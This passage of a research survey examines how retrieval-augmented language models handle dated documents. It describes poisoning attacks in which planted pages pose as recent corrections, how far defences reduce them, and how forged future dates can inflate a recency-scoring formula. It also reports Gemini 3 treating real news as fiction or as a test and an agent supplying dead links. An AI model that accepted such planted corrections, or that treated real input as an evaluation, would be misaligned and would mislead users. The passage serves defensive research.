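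Lu and colleagues compared ToxicRAG with their own copy of AuthChain, in which the authority passage also had to hint at a recent update. ToxicRAG beat this copy by 5 to 11 points on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but because both attacks suggest recency, the gap cannot be used to measure the effect of claiming to be newer. How to read AuthChain's results in the Monologue comparison depends on whether the original AuthChain also uses such hints.

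Nobody has tested these attacks with dates after the present. CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG and Monologue all describe a correction that has supposedly already happened. Attackers have good reason to avoid future dates, since Peng and colleagues found that models asked to judge future-dated passages could often recognise them as false. None of the printed prompts gives the model today's date. A test could change only the date of the correction in a Monologue document, as in the comparison suggested earlier for ConflictBank. Until someone does this, the high success rates of update attacks are evidence of how models respond to stories of change, but they don't isolate the effect of a late date.

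### Defences that use memory or other documents

Tran and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act: retrieval, reranking, generation, or tracing a bad answer back to its source afterwards. The experiments on update attacks mostly concern generation. Zhao and colleagues tried four defences against the same poisoned documents:

- InstructRAG has the model explain how the retrieved texts support an answer.
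- Paraphrasing rewrites each retrieved passage before the model reads it, in case the attack depends on exact wording.
- An isolation defence based on RobustRAG has the model read each passage separately and then combines the answers.
- Astute RAG compares the retrieved texts with what the model remembers and settles the conflicts before answering.

The table gives the success rates of Monologue and AuthChain with Llama-3.1-8B, in the order Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

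| Defence | Monologue | AuthChain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 / 82 / 40% | 58 / 63 / 33% |
| InstructRAG | 71 / 75 / 50% | 59 / 68 / 26% |
| Paraphrasing | 63 / 77 / 39% | 60 / 59 / 35% |
| Isolation | 43 / 39 / 20% | 41 / 32 / 21% |
| Astute RAG | 30 / 46 / 21% | 13 / 26 / 12% |

Asking for an explanation did little, and on MS MARCO, Monologue's success rate was higher with it, probably because the false document already explains why the sources disagree. Paraphrasing failed for a similar reason, since the reworded document still presents the false answer as a correction.

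Isolation roughly halved Monologue's success and removed most of its lead over AuthChain. When a model reads each passage alone, a false update cannot lead it to dismiss the genuine passages as outdated, so they count as separate evidence for the true answer. This explanation fits the figures, although they come from one run of 100 questions per collection.

Astute RAG was the most effective of the four defences against AuthChain on every collection. Against Monologue, it was the most effective only on Natural Questions, where the attack still succeeded 30% of the time. Isolation did better by 7 points on HotpotQA and about equally well on MS MARCO. Under Astute RAG, Monologue kept 37% to 56% of its original success rate, CorruptRAG-AK kept 53% to 59%, and AuthChain kept 22% to 41%. Claiming that the remembered answer used to be right may therefore weaken a defence that relies on memory.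 However, prompt injection kept 35% to 73%, so the pattern is not specific to updates.

The defences in the CorruptRAG paper worked less well, partly because they address different attacks. Zhang and colleagues rephrased the user's question instead of the retrieved texts, which lowered the success of CorruptRAG-AS from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions and from 92% to 74% on MS MARCO. Much of the drop on MS MARCO came from the search finding the false text less often. Another defence used a language model to filter out texts containing explicit instructions. It caught 83% to 96% of the prompt injections but at most 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, which contain claims but no instructions. It also wrongly removed about 20% of the other texts.

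### The cost when the update is real

A defence that relies on memory or on agreement between sources will also reject some true reports. Suppose the model trained until January 2026 receives Xinhua's report from the day after Ternus took over, together with four older pages about Tim Cook. Its memory and the older pages indicate that Cook is still chief executive, and only the Xinhua report contradicts them. A poisoned document falsely reporting a chief executive's departure would produce the same pattern, so a system that rejects it on these grounds must also reject Xinhua's report.

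Zhao and colleagues report how much each defence reduced the attacks, but not how many genuine updates it would have blocked. The closest measurement comes from Wu and colleagues' confidence-based system. With it, GPT-4o adopted false values about a third as often, but kept a wrong answer despite a correct page about four times as often. The second error would probably be more common for facts that have recently changed. In the *HoH* test, models without documents seldom knew the new answer, so memory could rarely have helped them choose correctly.

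Rejecting an apparent update does much less harm when the fact is permanent. A model that firmly remembers who won the first World Cup loses little by rejecting a single page that claims otherwise, however recent the page appears, because only a genuine correction could justify a change. A system could therefore rely more on memory for facts that cannot change and less for facts that change often, for example by using Zhang and Choi's duration estimates. This would protect against many of the examples printed in CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG without blocking news about office-holders. However, it would leave the system most exposed on facts that change, which are the ones people need retrieval for. None of the attack papers tests this approach.

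For mutable facts, Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring several sources before a system overturns an established answer. Other outlets report a real change at a company like Apple within hours, whereas a planted page has no supporting sources unless the attacker plants more. Waiting for more sources causes little delay for prominent facts, but a change in the leadership of a small charity may only ever appear on its own website. The researchers also suggest cryptographic signatures, which would identify a document's publisher and so help a system judge how reliable the page is, but would not prove that the update had taken place.

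## Gemini 3: a model that doubted evidence dated after its training

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave Google's Gemini 3 several true articles to show that the year was 2025, and it labelled them as fakes. Waiting for several sources, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, would not have helped, because all the articles came from a year that the model treated as still in the future. A late date can make a document more persuasive only if the model treats that date as having arrived.

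### Karpathy's conversation

*A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced the model's release on 18 November. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had access to it one day earlier. According to a report in BusinessGhana, the model's main training data apparently ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. Karpathy told it that the date was 17 November 2025 and showed it news articles, images and Google search results. It replied that he was trying to trick it and that the material was AI-generated, and it listed details in the images as supposed proof.

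Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised. It wrote, "My internal clock was wrong," and confirmed the headlines he had given it, including one about a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

The model rejected these headlines when they came from the user and accepted them when they came from its own search. That distinction is reasonable, since a user can forge a screenshot more easily than the output of a search tool. But the search also gave the model more material than Karpathy did, so we cannot tell from the conversation whether the source or the amount of evidence changed its answer. The other press reports add no independent evidence. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* and Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles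 to accept the year 2025* both retell the exchange Karpathy described on X.

Gemini 3 had good reason to doubt a stranger's screenshots, but not to be sure that the year was 2024. Developers usually take months to test and release a model after its training ends. If Gemini 3's data ended in December 2024, its newest data was more than ten months old at release, and a model that assumed the present year was the year of its newest data would have been wrong on every day of its public use.

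Users had reported similar trouble with the previous version. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user describes showing the model a picture from a security camera. The model responded that the year was wrong. The user played along and eventually got it to agree that he was sending information from 2025 to a model in April 2024, which let it accept the picture without changing its own date.

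### Doubt in the reasoning, news in the answer

Karpathy's model had no search results of its own at first. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post Jeff Kaufman published on 12 February, describes a test of Gemini 3.0 Pro with search results. Kaufman asked it four questions about current affairs and compared its answers with the "thinking" text it produced beforehand.

When he asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had called the search results suspicious because they were dated 2026 and referred to a second Trump term, which it took for satire or an alternate reality. Asked about the leading language models, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative. When asked about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House, it concluded that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody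 was testing it. The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, which the model treated as further evidence of a test.

The last question was about the most surprising events of 2026 so far. The model considered that the system clock might be wrong or that the user might want predictions, and it planned to present a forecast as if it were current news. Overall, Kaufman judges that Gemini nearly always reaches a reasonable answer but spends a lot of time and text treating the present as hypothetical.

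The model's answer about Hegseth followed the retrieved documents, even though its reasoning treated them as invented. A researcher who recorded only answers would count this as trust in dated text, and one who read only the reasoning would wrongly expect the model to ignore the search results. GPT-4o showed a similar split in MisBench between judging a passage false and using the passage's answer.

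Whether a model accepts a document or only plays along with it can sometimes affect the user. A model that names an office-holder gives the same name either way. But if it writes a forecast in the style of news, it could report that a scheduled event took place when the event had been cancelled. Kaufman does not print the answer to his fourth question, so it is unclear whether this happened.

The reasoning text is also an imperfect record. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post, notes that Google shows users a lightly summarised version of it. Das (2026), in *TIME*, cites several studies in which reasoning text did not reliably reflect the computation behind the final answer. The remarks about satire may therefore have had little influence on what the model did next. Kaufman's first example came from the first question he thought of trying, which suggests the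 doubt was common, but he does not measure how often it occurred.

The LessWrong post describes the same pattern with a document the user supplied. Its author writes a nonfiction newsletter about AI and asked Gemini 3 to edit it. The system prompt (the operator's instructions, given before the conversation) gave the date as 18 November 2025. The model took this for a future date and treated the newsletter as fiction, partly because it considered GPT-5 an imaginary model. It then edited the newsletter for clarity and consistency.

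In at least one case, the answer itself was bad. A user reports in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* that a coding agent offered to add references about a war to his website, and that every link it supplied led to a missing page. The agent then explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user working links. The mistake about the date may not have caused the bad links, because a model that is not searching the web can invent links whatever year it assumes.

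These reports all concern one family of models, and people are more likely to post about a strange failure than an uneventful answer. The reports show that the fault occurred in ordinary use and lasted from the release of Gemini 3 into 2026, but not how often it occurred. They do not cover later Gemini models.

### How doubt about the year weakens a true document

The earlier odds calculation assumed that the document date had already arrived. To include doubt about that, let *q* be the probability that the reader gives to the date having arrived. A page from a date that has not arrived cannot be an honest report, so the chance that the page is accurate falls from *r* to *qr*, and the odds of its answer against the remembered one become

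odds = c·qr / ((1 − c)(1 − qr)).

Take a page dated one year after the cutoff, with r = 0.9 and a 25% chance that the fact has changed. If the reader is sure that the date has arrived, the odds are 3 to 1 for the page. If q is 0.5, they fall to about 0.27, or nearly 4 to 1 against it. The page's answer comes out ahead only if q is above about 0.83. A reader can therefore keep an outdated answer while thinking it quite likely that the page's date is genuine. (The formula leaves *c* unchanged. Had the date not arrived, there would also have been less time for the fact to change, so the true odds would be slightly worse for the page.)

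Training may encourage this doubt. Any training text dated after the cutoff must be a forecast, a schedule, fiction or a mistake. A model that has learned this pattern will misjudge true news from after the cutoff once people start using the model. Tests may reinforce the pattern, since collections such as ConflictBank contain many invented texts with late dates. The LessWrong post reports that Gemini 3 can reproduce a string included in the files of BIG-bench, a large set of AI tests, and infers that Google probably trained on benchmark data. Such training might make a model quicker to mistake real news for a test, though the string alone doesn't establish that connection.

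This also casts doubt on the high detection rates for future-dated passages in MisBench. The test had no true passages, so a model that rejected every date after its training could score just as well, but it would also reject current news. If an operator told such a model to discard documents it found implausible, the doubts that were harmless in Kaufman's examples could lead it to remove correct answers.

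### Which year a model assumes

When nobody tells a model the date, the year it states depends heavily on the examples developers use to teach it to follow instructions. Van Adrichem and colleagues traced this in OLMo2, an open model whose training data they could inspect. Before instruction training, the versions with 1 and 7 billion weights gave different years for different prompts, with averages between 2011 and 2016. Afterwards, both answered 2023 every time, which was the year their main training data ended and the most frequent year in the instruction examples.

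To test whether the examples were responsible, the researchers added a fixed amount to every four-digit number in them and trained new copies of the smaller model. When they added 200, the model gave the year as 2223. When they instead removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, it consistently gave 2021. Instruction training thus led the model to give one year consistently, and the years in the examples determined which one. If a developer reuses older examples, a new model could give a year well before its training cutoff.

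Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a possible case of this from the programmer Simon Willison. He asked Nano Banana, Google's image model, about events in December 2024, and its reply placed that date in the future, although the model's documented cutoff was June 2025. A model that makes this error could treat a document as future-dated even if its training data covered the document's date.

The OLMo2 models behaved very differently when the prompt named an event without a year. The researchers gave them openings such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028, and checked whether the next verb was in the past tense or in the present or future. The past tense remained more probable even for events that had not happened, so these models apparently needed an explicit year to place something in the future. Gemini 3 treated even names such as GPT-5.2 as signs of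 fiction, so removing the date from a true report might not be enough to make such a model accept it.

### Telling the model today's date

Developers often deal with the problem by writing the date into the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that Meta does this for Llama 3. Gemini 3 also had the date in its context in the LessWrong example and in at least one of Kaufman's, but both times it treated the date as part of a scenario.

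A model can also state the date correctly and then misapply it. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, a user posts the model's comments on a long document. The model gave the current date as 3 April 2025, but described fires in January 2025, an article from 25 March and web pages accessed on 1 April as being in the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the year a model names and the year its verb tenses imply, although one user's example can't show that the cause is the same.

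Search helped in Karpathy's case, and perhaps in others. Users in the thread about Gemini 2.5 found that the Gemini website gave the right date, while Google AI Studio, the company's site for developers, gave the date as May 2024. One reply explained that the website gives the model tools to look up the date. But Kaufman's examples all involved search, and the model's reasoning still showed doubt. Search results add evidence about the present, but a model that has already classed late dates as fictional can treat the new evidence as fictional too.

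### EvolveBench: late passages and impossible questions

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) systematically tested how models handle mismatched dates. It asked 15 models about countries, companies, athletes and organisations, using facts collected up to the end of 2024. In one test, the models received a question about a past date and a passage about the current situation. For example, a model might be asked who was US president on 11 July 2007 and given a passage about Donald Trump's election on 5 November 2024. The passage is accurate but does not apply to 2007, so the model has to answer "George W. Bush" from memory.

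Zhu and colleagues then removed the dates from the passages and kept the other settings the same. The table shows how often five models gave the right answer and how often they gave the passage's answer.

| Model | Right answer, dated passage | Passage's answer, dated passage | Right answer, undated passage | Passage's answer, undated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 14.6% | 45.9% | 39.6% |
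| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.1% | 15.0% | 55.4% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.1% | 3.0% | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.6% | 64.2% | 10.1% | 88.2% |
| Phi-4 | 9.9% | 77.8% | 8.1% | 86.2% |

All five models followed the passage less often when it included its late date. GPT-4o's rate fell by 25 percentage points and Phi-4's by about 8. This comparison is close to the one suggested earlier for ConflictBank. The questions concerned an earlier year, so the models were right to rely on the passage less. They were using its date to judge whether it applied, though Qwen2.5-72B and Phi-4 still gave the passage's answer most of the time.

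Leaving out the date also changed the kinds of error the models made. In GPT-4o, answers that were neither right nor taken from the passage fell from 28.1% to 14.4%, so right answers fell by only 11 points while answers taken from the passage rose by 25. The test did not include passages with an early date or questions about the present, so it cannot show whether a late date would make models more likely to use a passage that does apply.

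Passages from after the date in question misled the models more than passages from before it. When Zhu and colleagues asked about the end of 2024 and supplied a passage about a previous office-holder or team, accuracy in five models fell by an average of 18% of its original level. When they asked about the past and supplied a current passage, it fell by 48%. They conclude that models notice outdated text more easily than text from after the date in question. Accuracy without any passage was similar in the two tests, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences in what the models remembered. It might come from the passages, because one about a past term of office can state when the term ended, while one about the present holder can give only a start date. An end date is the kind of detail that helped the large models in Ahmed and colleagues' tests.

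Zhu and colleagues also tested unanswerable questions, this time without passages. Some were about a date before the relevant records began, such as the US president in 1712, and others were about a date in 2050. The correct reply was "Unknown", which GPT-4o gave for 99.4% of the 2050 questions, Qwen2.5-7B for 98.2% and Llama-3-8B for only 2.0%. The researchers report that most models did better on the early dates and name Phi-4 as the exception, but GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B also did slightly better on 2050 than on the early dates.

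Whether a model assumes it is 2024 or 2026, 2050 is in the future, so a model with Gemini 3's fault could get a perfect score. To detect the fault, an experimenter would have to use true documents dated between the training cutoff and the day of the test, and compare the model's answers with and without the correct date in the prompt. Kaufman's questions fell in that period, but he asked only four and tested only one model.

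## Whether a retrieval system can check a document's date

A model that compares a document's date with today's date still needs the document's date to be right. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before a chosen date and checked the results. For 71% of their questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after that date. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

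### Old pages with new content

Researchers often test forecasting models on questions whose outcomes are already known, and use a date filter to keep the outcome out of the search results. El Lahib and colleagues took 393 such questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and set the filter to the day each question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question from each search engine. A language model graded every page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (the answer itself). Grades of 3 and 4 count as "major" information. On 134 pages that people also graded, the model gave the same grade 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as equal.

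The rates are high partly because a question counts if even one page out of 100 reveals the answer. Among 93 questions from 2025 with at least one such page, the average was 2.6 per question. A system that reads only five results would encounter one less often, unless the search engine ranks these pages near the top.

The later information got past the filter in several ways. One question, which opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The results included a database first published in 2017, which its operators had updated with launches up to 2023. They also included a 2016 article whose text was unchanged, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. For a question about war between the US and Iran, a timeline that ran to 2025 gave a strong hint because it listed no war. Another page gave 2020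 as the date of its last update but included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

Only the last of these pages clearly had a wrong date. The missile database did appear in 2017, but that date is little help in working out when someone wrote a particular line in it. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a Yahoo Finance page of past share prices, which keeps its address and its old indexed date while the table grows every day. Older pages have had more time to change, and the share of pages with later information was about 46% for questions from 2021 and 2022 but 27% for those from 2025.

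The model used later information when the retrieved pages contained it. El Lahib and colleagues measured its forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with pages graded 3 or 4. It drew on pages that reported the outcome even though the prompt gave the question's opening date and stated that the event had not yet happened. The prompt did not give today's date, so the model may have taken the pages as current.

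All these errors make text look older than it is, but dating errors can also make text look newer, which is what someone planting a false update wants. Search Engine Land's *Google explains how dates within search results snippets work* reports that some publishers had made stories look more recent to Google News than they were, intentionally or not. Google tells site owners that it estimates a page's date from several signals because any one of them can be wrong. The combined estimate can also be wrong, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Wrong Dates In Google Search Results Does Not Imply Site Quality Issues* notes that Google has shown future dates in its results.

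### Four dates for one page

A retrieval system could use the date in a page's text, the date in the publisher's metadata, the date a crawler (a program that collects web pages) first collected the page, or the date its content last changed. Some of these dates are easier for an author to forge than others, depending on who records them.

| Date | Who records it | Can the author make it too early? | Can the author make it too late? |
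|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed in the text | The author | Yes | Yes, even later than today |
| Publisher's metadata | Whoever runs the site | Yes, with control of the site | Yes, with control of the site |
| First seen | The crawler's operator | No | Yes, up to today, by moving old text to a new address |
| Content last changed | The crawler's operator, by comparing stored copies | No earlier than the last copy without the change | Yes, up to today, by making a trivial edit |

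The last two rows apply only if the site shows the crawler the same text as everyone else and stored copies exist. A copy of the missile database from 2017 would reveal that the 2023 launches were new, but a record that a crawler first saw its address in 2017 would not.

The date of a stored copy is the latest possible date for the text, since the text must have existed before the crawler copied it. The events it reports set an earliest possible date. For example, a page written in 2020 could not truthfully report Finland's entry into NATO as having happened. These limits can reveal a page whose stated date is too early, or one whose stated publication date is later than the day the crawler copied it.

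Neither limit helps much against a new page with false content. Suppose an attacker publishes a page today naming an invented successor to John Ternus. All four dates can correctly be today's. The first-seen date stops the attacker from passing the page off as an old record, but it isn't evidence that Ternus has left.

Systems differ in which date they use first. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of forecasting tests built on about 18.8 million news articles, uses the date in the publisher's metadata, or the crawl date if there is none. It warns that a wrongly early date could expose later information, but such a date would come from the metadata. Using the crawl date first would avoid this, but it would treat an old article as new if the crawler found it late.

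### Scoring documents by how recent they are

Some systems use the date to rank documents as well as to filter them. Grofsky (2025), in *Solving Freshness in RAG*, first finds the documents closest in meaning to the question and then reorders them by

score = α · cos(q, d) + (1 − α) · 0.5^(age/h),

where cos(q, d) is the cosine similarity between question and document, age is the document's age in days, and *h* is the half-life, the number of days in which the recency term falls by half. The default values are α = 0.7 and h = 14. A document from today therefore gets a bonus of 0.3, one from two weeks ago 0.15, and one from four weeks ago 0.075.

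The table applies this to the question of who runs Apple, asked on 7 October 2026. The similarities are invented for illustration.

| Page | Similarity | Age in days | Recency term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 profile of Tim Cook | 0.85 | about 1,200 | 0.00 | 0.595 |
| Report on Ternus, 2 September 2026 | 0.80 | 35 | 0.18 | 0.613 |
| False page dated today | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.790 |
| False page dated 4 November 2026 | 0.70 | −28 | 4.00 | 1.690 |

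In the first two rows, the recency term works as intended and moves the true report above the old profile. But it also ranks the false page above both, even though that page matches the question least well. Today's date adds as much to a page's score as an extra 0.43 of similarity (0.3 / 0.7), and the formula doesn't check whether the date is correct.

The last row shows what happens if the code subtracts the document date from today's date without limiting the result. A future date gives a negative age, and the recency term doubles for every 14 days the date lies ahead. No accurately dated document can score above 1, but a page dated 25 days ahead would, even with a similarity of zero, if it reached the list of candidates. One dated a year ahead would score about 21 million. These scores are calculated from the formula, as Grofsky neither discusses nor tests future timestamps. Setting negative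 ages to zero would give the future-dated page 0.790, which still includes the full recency bonus. Treating its date as unknown would remove the bonus.

Grofsky's results show that the formula, which scores newer records higher, finds them. On 849,579 computer logon events, the top ten results included at least one of the newest relevant records for every test query, but for none of the queries when the system ranked by similarity alone. The only scores reported in these tests were 0, 0.667 and 1, which suggests there were very few queries. Machines recorded the logon times, and the test included no false dates or conflicting claims.

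*DeFuzzRAG* (Chen, Chen and Chen, 2026) uses the time a text is about instead of its age. The paper proves that similarity alone can't put dates in order, because the similarity of 1975 to 1980 equals that of 1980 to 1975. In its system, a small language model turns phrases such as "a few years after the war" into a range of years, and the system drops documents whose range does not overlap the one in the question. With vague wording, the share of questions for which it found a document from the right period rose from 67.1% to 77.7%. Another standard search model reached 74.3% without the extra step, so part of the gain comes from the choice of a weaker baseline.

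This checks whether a document is about the right period, but not whether its claims or its date are genuine. A false page about Apple in October 2026 would pass the check for a question about October 2026. Very broad texts also pass easily. In one of the paper's examples, a passage comparing the Cold War with the Napoleonic era was assigned the range 1799 to 1991 and passed a filter for events before 1975.

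### Comparing documents with today's date

Stating the present date in the prompt is easy, and a model cannot reliably recognise a future date without it. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gives every forecasting model the current time but does not test the models without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Even with the current time, Claude Sonnet 5 took undated pages about an American football team's 2018 win to be about the match it was forecasting. A model may also reject the stated date, as the Gemini 3 reports show. If an operator forgets to update the date, current news will appear to come from the future.

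The system can also compare dates itself, before any text reaches the model. Tao and colleagues collected search results every two days from 14 September 2026 and hid any item dated later than the day of the search. Only 36.8% of their documents had a date, and 6.7% of those, about 2.5% of the total, were dated after the day of retrieval. Most of these were previews of sports events and pages set up for the final score, which carried the date of the match. The rule hid these ordinary pages along with any forgeries, although a preview might be the best source for someone asking when a match starts.

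Flagging a future-dated document for the model would do less damage than deleting it, especially if the system separates the publication date from the date of the event. The system would then not flag a schedule published in May for a handover in September, or a forecast for 2031 published today. Google likewise tells publishers not to enter a future date or the date of the event a page describes. Allowing a margin of one day would avoid flagging correctly dated news from time zones where it is already tomorrow. No published test shows how much such flags reduce false answers, and a forger can avoid them by using today's date.

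### Answering from a snapshot

El Lahib and colleagues recommend using a snapshot, a stored collection of pages as they stood on a given date, but did not test it. For 60 questions, Tao and colleagues stored search results before the outcome was known, then repeated the searches afterwards, with and without each search service's date filter, and compared the results. The table gives the share of questions for which the results nearly stated the outcome.

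| Source of results | No date filter | With date filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87% | 60% |
| Exa | 90% | 92% |
| Serper | 73% | 43% |
| Stored earlier from Tavily | 10% | not needed |

Exa's filter removed every result with a known later date but let through the 61% that had no date. Tao and colleagues say most of the 10% flagged for stored results is not leakage, because the grader sometimes flagged facts that were already public or articles about an earlier game.

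Storing the search results also preserves their order. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched Google for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018. The results gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Each page may be old, but the search engine's selection of pages was influenced by later events.

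Limiting search to an archive of dated pages reduces coverage. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built an archive of about 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all from before 1 July 2026. Searching only this archive improved eight models' forecasts about four fifths as much as searching both the archive and the live web. The gap was larger for technology, health and culture, probably because company and regulator pages mattered more there and the archive lacked them.

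When the models could also search the live web, a separate language model checked whether each page's text had been public before 1 July. It let through plans and forecasts published before then, but withheld any page whose timing was unclear. In the runs that used only web search, it withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. Some of the withheld pages must have been public before the cutoff, but Wang and colleagues do not say how many.

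For everyday questions, a snapshot has to be recent and the answer has to state its date. A snapshot from 31 August 2026 would correctly support "Tim Cook, as of 31 August" and could include the announcement that Ternus was due to follow, but it could not confirm that he had taken over. A snapshot also keeps mistakes that the publisher later corrected. *Hindcast* (2026), which tests forecasters on an archive of Reddit posts, keeps each post even if its author later edits or deletes it. This is useful in an experiment, but it would also preserve a false post that moderators had removed. A page that an attacker planted before the snapshot also stays in, because its date is genuine.

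### Asking for independent confirmation

Since a false page can have a correct date, some checks have to test the claim itself. A system could require a second, independent source before it changes its answer about a stable fact, such as a birthplace, where waiting does little harm. The tests of isolation as a defence against poisoned documents give this some support, but nobody seems to have tested a rule that applies only to stable facts.

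El Lahib and colleagues offer a weaker hint. Their model forecast slightly better with pages graded 3 or 4 (a score of 0.108, where lower is better) than with only the pages that gave the answer (0.129), and they attribute this to corroboration. The median score was 0.014 in both cases, so the difference came from a minority of questions. The two sets of pages also differed in content.

The number of pages that repeat a claim is a poor measure of how well it is confirmed. Tao and colleagues merge near-identical results so that repeated coverage does not look like extra evidence, but articles with different wording can still share a source or an error. In an example from Wang and colleagues, every published forecast had overestimated a film's opening takings, so further searching only returned the same mistake. These were predictions, not reports of fact, but news sites that rewrite one false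 press release would create the same problem.

A strict rule requiring independent confirmation would also reject legitimate text. An archive that finds a birth certificate may be the only source for a corrected birthplace, and a publisher's correction notice may have no second source either. Schedules are harder because outsiders cannot confirm them independently. When a company announces its next chief executive, every report depends on the company, so its own statement is better evidence than ten articles about it. However, Wang and colleagues found that several models preferred a specific launch date from social media to a newer official statement, so a system that requires confirmation also has to check who is confirming the claim.
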